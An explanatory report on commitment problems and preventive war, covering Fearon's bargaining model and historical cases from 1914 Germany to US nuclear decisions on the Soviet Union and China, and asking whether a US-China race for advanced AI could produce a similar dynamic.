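# Commitment problems and war between great powers: why rational states might fight over a technology shift

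## Why war between rational states needs explaining

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two states could make a deal that both prefer to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain wars over shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger, through economic growth or a new weapon, cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength later, so a rival that fears it may attack while the rival still can. German leaders had a similar fear about Russia in 1914. Some analysts now ask whether a race to build advanced AI could create the same problem between the United States and China.

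Commitment problems are one explanation for why rational states go to war when a negotiated deal would leave both better off. States have conflicts because they want the same things, but war kills people and ruins part of what the two sides are fighting over, and it still ends with some division of the stakes. Had they agreed on that division beforehand, both would have avoided the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon made this waste central to the subject. Even wars that leaders wanted and won are wasteful, because the winner could have had the same result with smaller losses.

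### The bargaining range

Two states dispute a province worth 100 to each. If they fight, the stronger state wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. The stronger state should accept anything above 50. The weaker state needs to keep 30, so it will concede up to 70. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. This set of divisions is called the bargaining range.

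In general, if the good is worth 1 and p is one state's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus that state's cost of war to p plus its rival's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, 20 in this example, so a range exists whenever war is costly. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a war over something trivial is very costly in this sense even if few people die in it.

A peaceful deal is possible even when the present border gives one state less than it could expect from war. Suppose the stronger state holds 80 today and the weaker state holds 20. The weaker state could expect 30 from fighting, so its threat to fight is credible. But war is worth only 50 to the stronger state, which does better by giving up a little more than 10. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, uses the same set-up to show that the two sides can never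 both prefer war to the existing border. He adds that even a state certain to lose has some bargaining power. If the stronger state were sure of victory, war would still be worth only 90 to it, so it might let its opponent keep up to 10 to avoid fighting.

Fearon's proof needs three assumptions. First, both states recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither state prefers a gamble for the whole good to a certain share with the same average value. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred the gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the good can be divided finely enough for at least one division to fall within the range that both states prefer to war.

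### Three answers that stop short

The most familiar explanation of war is anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. Fearon quotes Kenneth Waltz's version, that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." He agrees that no such authority exists but disputes that its absence explains war. Anarchy explains why a state is able to attack, but not why it would choose an attack worth 50 over a settlement worth 60.

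Another common answer, that states fight when the expected gains exceed the expected costs, is incomplete because it leaves out what they could get by settling. In the example, if the stronger state holds only 40 today, a war worth 50 would improve its position. But the weaker state would hand over 15 more rather than fight, which would give the stronger state 55 without a war. War is rational for both sides only if no available settlement would leave both better off. Here such a settlement exists, because the two war payoffs add up to 80 and there is 100 to share.

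A rival's growing power is another possible reason for war. In this report, the rising state is the one whose chance of winning is about to increase, and the declining state is its opponent. A preventive war is one begun to stop a future shift of power, when no attack by the other side is imminent. Fearon found two gaps in the argument that fear of such a shift is enough to explain war. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to buy the declining state off with concessions now and promises of more later. War will also still be wasteful after the shift, so it is not obvious why the declining state should expect an attack then. Growth alone does not remove the bargaining range, so for war to occur, something must also stop the two states from making a deal that covers the periods before and after the shift.

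### Private information

Two states may fail to settle because they disagree about where the range lies. One cause is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. Suppose war still costs each side 10, and the stronger state puts its chance of winning at 0.6. The supposedly weaker state has private information about its own army and puts its own chance at 0.7. The stronger state then wants at least 50 and the weaker at least 60, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

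Different information does not by itself explain war, because the two states could compare their evidence and settle. Fearon argued that they may fail to do so because each can also gain by misleading the other. Suppose the stronger state can make one demand but does not know how much war would cost its rival. It thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the cost is 10, in which case the rival would concede up to 70, and a 0.6 chance that it is 30, in which case the rival would concede up to 90. If the stronger state demands 70, the rival will accept in either case. If it demands 90, it has a 0.6 chance of getting 90 and a 0.4 chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 74. The stronger state therefore rationally demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

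Asking the rival does not help, since a rival with a cost of 30 would also say that its cost was 10. Fearon proves that, in a model of this kind, announcements that do not themselves affect either side's payoffs do not change the risk of war. A state can make its statements believable by accepting a sacrifice to back them, but the usual ways of doing so, such as mobilising troops, can bring war closer.

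The war of 1904 between Japan and Russia is his clearest case. Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria largely because they were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better information. Its spies had given it an accurate picture of Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own untested army. Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

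Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) accepts that private information is important in explaining some wars but identifies others that it explains badly. Fighting teaches each side what the other can do, so wars caused by private information should be short. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. The approach to war in 1939 is also hard to explain this way. For much of the 1930s, British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions to find out whether he would stop. They went to war after they had become fairly sure of his aims, because they were unwilling to satisfy them. In a model where private information is the only obstacle, a state that knows what concessions would satisfy its opponent always prefers making them to fighting. Powell allows that Germany may still have doubted British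 resolve in 1939, but he finds that doubt a poor explanation of the all-out air offensive in the summer of 1940.

### Commitment problems

States can also fail to settle even when they agree completely about each other's strength and motives, because without an enforcer a settlement lasts only while each side still wants it. Anarchy does matter here, and this reason is more specific than the one Waltz gave.

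In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. They were hardly worth a war. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use the stronger position the islands gave him to demand more, and he could not credibly promise restraint. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed, though both governments had wanted to avoid it. Fearon offers this only as a possible example of a commitment problem, because private information also hindered the negotiations.

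Pre-emptive war, which a state begins because it thinks the other side is about to attack, can come from the same inability to promise. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a truce. Between states, the temptation depends on how much striking first improves the odds of winning. Suppose two states are dividing 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the stronger state wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when its rival does, it will hold off only if it gets at least 65. The rival wins with probability 0.55 when it attacks first, so it will hold off only if it gets at least 45. Together they need 110, which is more than there is to divide. Some divisions are still better for both states than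 war, because only one of them can strike first, but no division removes the temptation for both.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently overestimated the value of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other obstacles to a settlement harder to overcome.

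Fearon gave more weight to preventive war. The rising state would willingly promise today to keep its later demands modest, but once it has grown it will have no reason to keep the promise, and the declining state can foresee this. Fearon also supplied a model with more than one period, which is needed to work out how much the rising state must grow before attacking it becomes rational.

### Goods that do not divide

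Some goods seem impossible to divide. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. If the only possible outcomes are 0 and 100, neither lies between 50 and 70, so one side will prefer to fight.

Fearon accepted that disputes over indivisible goods could lead to war, but doubted that this happens often. States can compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another matter, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. In principle, the two candidates for the Spanish throne could have taken turns. Probably nobody thought of it, and it would have offended too many conventions to work at home, but that obstacle comes from domestic politics, not from the throne being inherently indivisible.

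Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. With the numbers used above, war over a throne is a lottery at odds of 60 to 40 that leaves the two sides with 50 and 30 on average, after the losses from fighting. If they drew lots at the same odds instead, they would average 60 and 40 without dividing the throne, so both prefer the draw. But whoever loses the draw has nothing and can still expect 50 or 30 from going to war, so the loser will break the agreement. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if it binds them. A deal better than war exists, but there is no way to hold the loser to it, which is the definition of a commitment problem. On this view, only two rationalist explanations remain.

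Sacred places are the hardest test, since a believer may refuse to stake a shrine on a lottery. Slantchev answers that religious groups have shared such places, by splitting them or using them on alternate days, when neither could hope to drive the other out. He also warns that claiming a place is indivisible is a convenient bluff, though leaders can act as if the claim were true where the public believes it. Powell's reasoning seems sound here too, because war also stakes the shrine on a gamble, and a worse one. But his reasoning does not explain why people will accept that gamble and refuse the less destructive one.

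### What the argument leaves out

The example assumes that peace costs nothing. Powell and Slantchev both point out that states may have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and that the cost of a long armed peace can exceed the expected cost of one war to remove the threat. The bargaining range may then disappear.

A larger simplification is to treat each state as one rational decision-maker who bears the losses from its own wars. This leaves out leaders who may gain from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses, in which case their choice to fight is not a puzzle. It also leaves out rulers who gamble on war because they expect to lose office in peacetime, and plain misjudgement. Finally, it leaves out factions within a state that cannot make binding deals with each other, which Powell shows can lead to a war that two unified states would have avoided.

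Fearon thought domestic causes of war were very important in practice. He set them aside because nobody can say how much they explain without first knowing what rational, unified states would do. Working that out can also provide evidence that leaders are not fully rational. If private information about military strength often mattered a lot, rational leaders in a crisis should take a rival's stubbornness as a sign that their own side is more likely to lose than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear example of a leader reasoning this way.

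### Why the question has reached AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that expects its rival to gain this advantage sees itself as the declining state. That expectation may be wrong. Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI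 will not free any country from its vulnerability to nuclear retaliation. But a mistaken belief can also start a war. In November 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, in The Straits Times, reported plans for a dialogue between the two countries on superintelligence, with a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents.

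## Fear of rising rivals, 1914 to 1964

Governments worried about rising rivals long before anyone had a formal model of the problem. In 1914, facing a rising Russia, German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war, partly because they thought they would do worse in a later one. The United States faced a rising Soviet Union after 1945 and a rising China in the early 1960s. It held back both times, although some senior officials wanted to attack.

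### Germany and Russia in 1914

Russia had far more people than Germany but needed much longer to bring its army to the frontier. German war plans relied on this delay, since Germany meant to defeat France with most of its army before turning east. The delay was shrinking, according to figures in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. In 1906 German intelligence expected Russian mobilisation to take 30 days. The Russian General Staff put it at 16 to 18 days in 1911 and 13 to 15 in 1913, while Germany could mobilise against Russia in 12. Part of the fall may reflect different methods, since the first estimate was German and the later ones were Russian. But seven main railway lines ran to Russia's western borders by 1914, and France and Russia had agreed in 1913 to build more.

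The Russian army was also growing. A law of 1912 was to raise its peacetime strength from 1.2 million men in 1913 to 1.45 million in 1914. In October 1913, Tsar Nicholas II approved a further plan, the Great Programme. It would add half a million more men by 1917, according to Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*. German newspapers printed a burst of articles warning that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany struck first, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes citing the historians Fritz Fischer and Imanuel Geiss.

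Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, drew the same conclusion in private. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany should wage a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. In two or three years, he said, its enemies would be so strong that he did not know how he would deal with them. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, opposed the idea, and on 4 June he told the Bavarian ambassador that a preventive strike would topple several thrones.

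On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, which had Russian support, and on 6 July Bethmann promised German backing for whatever it decided. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, first published in 1969, Jarausch (2012) reconstructs Bethmann's reasons from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. Two General Staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power, had just reached the foreign ministry. On 7 July Riezler recorded Bethmann's view that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Russia's Great Programme happened to become final the same day. Riezler's next entry reads, "The future belongs to Russia which grows and grows."

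On Jarausch's reading, Bethmann took a calculated risk of a European war rather than setting out to start one. He hoped that Austria would defeat Serbia quickly without anyone else joining in, which would revive his only strong ally and might divide Russia from France. He thought a continental war against Russia and France was about as likely as a local one, and the General Staff promised him a good chance of winning it. He was willing to accept that war because he expected Russia to grow stronger and believed that waiting would leave Germany in a worse position. Only a world war, with Britain among Germany's enemies, seemed too dangerous. In 1918, after he had lost office, Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war." He recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being beaten, but not in two years' time.

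By the end of July, the pressure on Bethmann was closer to the logic of pre-emptive war. In a memorandum of 29 July, which a German document collection titles *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), Moltke pressed him for mobilisation against Russia. Moltke accepted that this would probably bring in France, because he thought a war on two fronts was coming anyway.

### How much the fear of Russia explains

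Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany used the assassination to start a continental war it had already decided on, as part of a bid for world power. Almost all historians now reject his claim that German leaders made this decision at a meeting in December 1912. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, shows that historians still disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered.

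Marc Trachtenberg finds that German leaders had a preventive motive for war, but argues that this does not make Germany mainly responsible, because its enemies reasoned the same way. The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, reportedly said in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July 1914 that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. But Castelnau privately believed that the army would be readier in a year, which makes his statement weaker evidence.

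Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred to keep things as they were and mobilised because they expected a war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war even to a successful Austrian campaign confined to Serbia. Stephen Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile, so the threat they meant to prevent was hypothetical. He also holds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely limited to soldiers with little political power. Trachtenberg's one striking piece of evidence against this is a note by the French president, Raymond Poincaré, from 6 August. Poincaré wrote that the worst thing that could happen would be for Germany to accept American mediation, because Germany would then stay as powerful as ever. The war had already started, so the note is poor evidence of why France entered it.

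Two other historians, Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that Bethmann was thinking of a preventive war. In Otte's view he was trying to keep the conflict between Austria and Serbia from spreading. Some of the evidence against their view is questionable, because Bethmann made his admission four years later, when he had reason to shift blame to the generals, and some scholars suspect that Riezler rewrote his diary entries for July 1914. Moltke's advice to Jagow and the staff studies do not depend on the honesty of Bethmann or Riezler, but they show what the army and the foreign ministry feared, not what Bethmann decided.

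Scholars disagree partly because they define preventive war differently. Some call a war preventive if fear of decline was one motive, others only if it was the main one. The war of 1914 meets the looser standard. Fearon doubted that it meets the stricter one, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way. He concluded that fear of Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. The evidence supports this view better than Fischer's or Otte's.

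German politics also contributed to the decline that German leaders feared. Niall Ferguson points out that Germany spent only 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces just before the war and could have afforded more. But its political institutions could not raise the money. The generals treated Russian growth as if only a war could stop it, though higher German taxes might have offset some of it.

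### The American atomic monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and for the next four years no other country had any. American officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, but they overestimated how long it would take. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might take twenty years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949.

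Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance have atomic weapons, and would destroy a rival's capacity to make them before the rival became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, reportedly said of the Russians, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Like Moltke, they argued for acting before a rival grew stronger, but in their case the rival did not yet have the weapon they feared.

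America's atomic monopoly was worth less in a war than it seemed. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but that it would not by itself make Moscow surrender and would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. A preventive war would therefore have been long, and America's allies would have suffered much of the damage.

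After the Soviet test, officials at the State and Defense Departments reviewed American strategy in a secret paper, NSC-68, finished in April 1950. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious harm. They considered starting a war but rejected the idea because they doubted that a surprise attack would force a surrender and thought many Americans would find it morally repugnant. They recommended a large military build-up instead.

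The Korean War, which began in June 1950, brought the argument over preventive war into public. In a Gallup poll that July, 14 per cent of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, urged Americans to become "aggressors for peace." President Truman answered in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and not of free countries. The same day, the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to. In private Truman was less consistent. In January 1952 he drafted an ultimatum in his journal that gave Moscow ten days to comply or face all-out war, but he never sent it.

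The last serious debate about preventive war came after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real danger. President Eisenhower, who had worried in a 1953 letter about the cost of endless deterrence, raised the question himself at several meetings of the National Security Council. But he did not think victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined and starving area stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government. Later that year he approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war.

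Moral objections and military doubts both weighed against attacking the Soviet Union, so it is hard to know whether either alone would have prevented an attack. The military doubts changed over time. In the late 1940s the United States had too few bombs to be confident of a quick victory. By 1954 it had well over a thousand, but the Soviet Union had bombs too, and could use them against Western Europe and perhaps American cities.

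### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States also tried to remove the problem by agreement. The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. Their advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe a ban backed only by inspections would work. Uranium mines and plants could supply either power stations or bombs, so a state could stay within the rules for years and then build weapons quickly.

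The committee proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous step, from mining onwards. Inspectors who found a national enrichment plant would not need to work out its purpose, because its existence would break the rules. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to respond with.

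Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, which he did at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to use their power to veto decisions to protect a country that broke the rules.

The order of the steps became the main difficulty. Every country, including the Soviet Union, would first have to accept the treaty, open its territory to surveys and inspectors, and place its atomic industry under the authority. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its bombs and could make more. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop production, dispose of its bombs and give the authority the rest of its technical knowledge. The plan set no dates for these steps.

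Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would remain.

Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy and its own bomb project before the United States disarmed. Gromyko wanted the United States to give up its bombs first and rely on a Soviet promise not to build any in secret. Neither government would accept the risk of going first. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that no one else could arm. Both governments might have preferred a world without the bomb, but each feared that the other would not carry out its side of an agreement.

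Soviet leaders also objected because they expected Western countries and their friends, who had a majority in the United Nations, to control the authority and so gain power over part of Soviet industry. Inspectors travelling through the country could also have found targets for American bombers. The United States hurt its case by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific that July, during the talks. On 30 December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

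Changing the order of steps might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had set up a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the United States did with its own. If so, no timetable would have satisfied him. The plan's failure did not lead to war. The United States had no agreement but was unwilling to attack, and it let the shift in power happen.

### China before its first test

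President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb seriously. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that China might be the main adversary of the United States by the end of the decade. That July his envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled bitterly by then, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

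The US Joint Chiefs listed other ways to stop China's nuclear programme, from diplomatic pressure and sabotage to air attack. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and discussed sending commandos against Chinese nuclear sites.

In the most careful study, Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council reached the opposite conclusion. He argued in April 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. China would have only a few weapons against thousands of American ones, so it would have good reason to be cautious. An attack might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found. Even a successful one would probably only delay the programme, since China could rebuild.

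On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites by the United States alone, and he accepted their advice. They preferred to let China's nuclear test go ahead. They left open an attack on the sites if the United States and China started fighting for some other reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow again about acting together. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who treated a Chinese bomb as a given.

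China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack on the suspected plutonium plant might therefore have started a war without preventing the test.

German leaders in 1914 thought that if they waited, they might lose the ability to win a major war. In 1964, US leaders expected their country to remain far stronger than China after China's first nuclear test, so they had much less to gain from an attack. The presidential election was also only weeks away, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint.

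### Taylor and Organski

In *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954), the historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." E. H. Carr had argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that the most serious wars were fought to make one's own country militarily stronger or, more often, to keep another country from becoming so.

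Taylor's claim depends on who counts as having started a war. Austria invaded Piedmont in 1859 and France declared war on Prussia in 1870, both fearing a neighbour's growth. But Cavour in Piedmont and Bismarck in Prussia wanted those wars and helped provoke them to enlarge their own states, so the same war can be preventive for one side and a war of conquest for the other.

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski offered a more general theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He argued that peace is safest when one state has a large lead in power, because that state has no need to fight and its challengers have no hope of winning. Many scholars then believed that peace was safest when rival states had roughly equal power, because neither could be confident of winning. Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and weaker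 states at the bottom. In his account, the dominant state and its friends have shaped the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit themselves, so they are satisfied with them.

Industrialisation upsets this arrangement. A large country that industrialises late can grow very quickly and catch up with states whose rapid growth is over. It may overtake the leader peacefully if it is content with the existing rules, as the United States overtook Britain, but if it is dissatisfied, war becomes most likely as the two approach equality. Power transition theory, as this account is known, gives more weight to growth inside each country and less to alliances than older balance-of-power thinking did. Organski expected China to become the most powerful state in time.

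Taylor argues that the declining state attacks, while Organski argues that the challenger does, usually before it has caught up in the first version of his theory. Germany in 1914 has been cast in both roles. Those who stress its fear of Russia see a declining state trying to stop a rival's growth, while power transition theorists have usually treated it as a rising challenger to Britain. Germany could have been both, since it was gaining on Britain and losing ground to Russia, but anyone who accepts this still has to explain which rivalry led to the war.

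Neither theory explains why the two sides do not make a bargain. Organski's dominant state could offer a growing challenger better terms before the challenger resorts to force. In 1914 Russia might have tried to calm Vienna and Berlin with a promise of restraint in the Balkans. Yet Jervis and colleagues record Trachtenberg's astonishment at how little thought governments gave to the possible terms of a settlement during the July crisis. The Baruch Plan talks had shown how a deal could fail because neither side trusted the other to complete it, but theories of great-power war did not take up the point for decades. In 1995 Fearon knew of only one work that had examined at any length why states facing a power shift cannot rely on each other's promises, Stephen Van Evera's 1984 dissertation.

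## Preventive war as a commitment problem (1995)

Van Evera had discussed the problem without a formal model. Fearon built one that shows how large a power shift must be before the declining state prefers to attack.

### How the model works

Two states divide a good worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts that division for the period or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole good from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by c. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period, then rises to p₂ and stays there.

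Both states value later payoffs less than present ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 next period is worth today. A payoff of 1 two periods away is worth δ², and so on, so having the whole good for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state fights in the first period, it can therefore expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

The declining state's expected payoff from waiting depends on the second period, when the rising state has its new strength. Fighting then would give the declining state (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state has no reason to leave it more than that, so in the second period and every later one it demands p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most the declining state will accept.

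In the first period the best offer the rising state can make is to demand nothing, which gives the declining state the whole good for one period. Accepting is then worth

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

The declining state attacks if fighting at once is worth more than this. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and cancelling what they share gives the condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The rising state's cost of war does not appear in the condition for war, because that state already prefers peace and is offering all it can in that period.

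### A worked example

Let δ be 0.9, so that the good is worth 10 in total. If the states fight, each loses 1, whoever wins, and p₁ is 0.3. If the declining state fights at once, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the good, so it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will grow to 0.5. In the second period, war would be worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state, so the rising state will leave it 0.4 per period from then on, which is also worth 4. Discounted to the first period, that is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Even if the declining state gets the whole good in the first period, accepting is worth only 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than the value of fighting immediately, so it attacks.

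| p₂ | Declining state's share in each later period | Most it can get by accepting | Fighting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.56 | 6.04 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 6 |

The two states stay at peace only in the first row. War begins once p₂ exceeds about 0.344, an increase of less than five percentage points. The threshold is this low because the rising state has only one period in which to make concessions to keep the peace, and one period's worth of the good is a tenth of what is at stake.

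Patience makes the commitment problem worse, because a patient state gives more weight to a permanent loss of power and less to one period of generous terms. If δ is 0.99 and war still costs a tenth of the good's total value, the tipping point falls to 0.304. In many other models of repeated dealings, patience helps, because states do not want to spoil future cooperation.

Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it. Doubling the cost to 2 raises the tipping point only to 0.356. The declining state would gain less from fighting now, but it would also gain less from fighting later, which allows the rising state to demand more. With p₂ at 0.5, the declining state would choose peace only if war cost it at least 6 of the 10, a nearly ruinous loss like the one Eisenhower foresaw in 1954.

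In a two-stage laboratory game, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, found fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, which supports the direction of the model's prediction. In each stage the rising side made an offer and the declining side accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the odds of winning moved towards the rising side. The result is weak evidence about governments, which face larger stakes and do not know the odds.

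### What the declining state fears

Fearon wrote that the idea of commitment problems could already be found in various forms in the literature, mixed with many others. His contribution was to separate it from those other explanations.

One of these was disagreement about power. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength. In the model they agree completely, and this agreement helps cause the war, because the declining state would have no reason to attack if it did not believe that its rival was about to become stronger.

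Preventive war can occur in Fearon's model even when neither state suspects the other's motives. In many accounts of how states drift into war, each arms for its own defence, unsure whether the other means harm. Here, both know that the other would like to avoid the costs of fighting. With p₂ at 0.5, the declining state would accept a deal in which its rival took nothing now and 0.44 per period later. That deal would be worth about 4 to the rising state, twice what it can expect from war. But once the rising state has grown, it can get 0.6 per period, and it would take that even if it were unaggressive and its rival understood its motives perfectly. Better information about motives would not help in this case, though Fearon thought that uncertainty about them surely mattered in practice.

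In the model, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept after the shift in power. It has no later attack to fear, because by then the rising state gets what it wants without one. The usual argument for preventive war was that the rising state would attack once it was strong enough.

Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. He argued that if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains with the United States, which depended on imports, even though it would not have invaded. One could predict this without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions, because fewer competing sellers would mean higher prices. The example clearly shows how a state can fear what would follow from peace, but it fits the model only loosely, because Iraq would have gained mainly economic leverage, with little effect on America's chance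 of winning a war.

The declining state has a commitment problem too. Suppose p₂ will be 0.5, and the declining state could bind itself today to fight later unless its rival kept its demands to 0.44. The rising state would then expect 4 from a war and 4.4 from restraint, so it would hold back, and the declining state would have no need to attack now. But when the time comes, the declining state can expect only 4 from fighting, so it will prefer any share above 0.4 to carrying out its threat. Fearon made the general point that if the declining state could commit to fight later, its bargaining power would not fall. With these numbers, that is true only for moderate shifts. If p₂ were 0.6, the rising state could expect 5 from a war and would fight rather than settle for 4.4.

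The result also depends heavily on who makes the demands. Fearon lets the rising state make them in every period, so it captures everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining state could capture those savings after the shift, it would keep 0.6 per period when p₂ is 0.5, and accepting would be worth 6.4. The tipping point would move from 0.344 to about 0.544. Small shifts are dangerous in the model partly because the declining state has no bargaining skill or leverage beyond its threat to fight.

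### Giving up new strength

The rising state loses most from its inability to promise, and it would do better if it could limit its own growth. If p₂ will be 0.5, it faces an immediate war, with a 0.3 chance of winning 10 and a cost of 1, for an expected payoff of 2. If it could hold p₂ down to 0.34, there would be peace, and it could take 0.04 in the first period and 0.44 in each later one, which is worth 4.

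Fearon suggested that if states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, the rising state may want to give away or limit some of its new strength so that the declining state has no reason to attack. Unlike a promise of restraint, this removes the rising state's ability to demand more later, so the declining state does not have to trust it.

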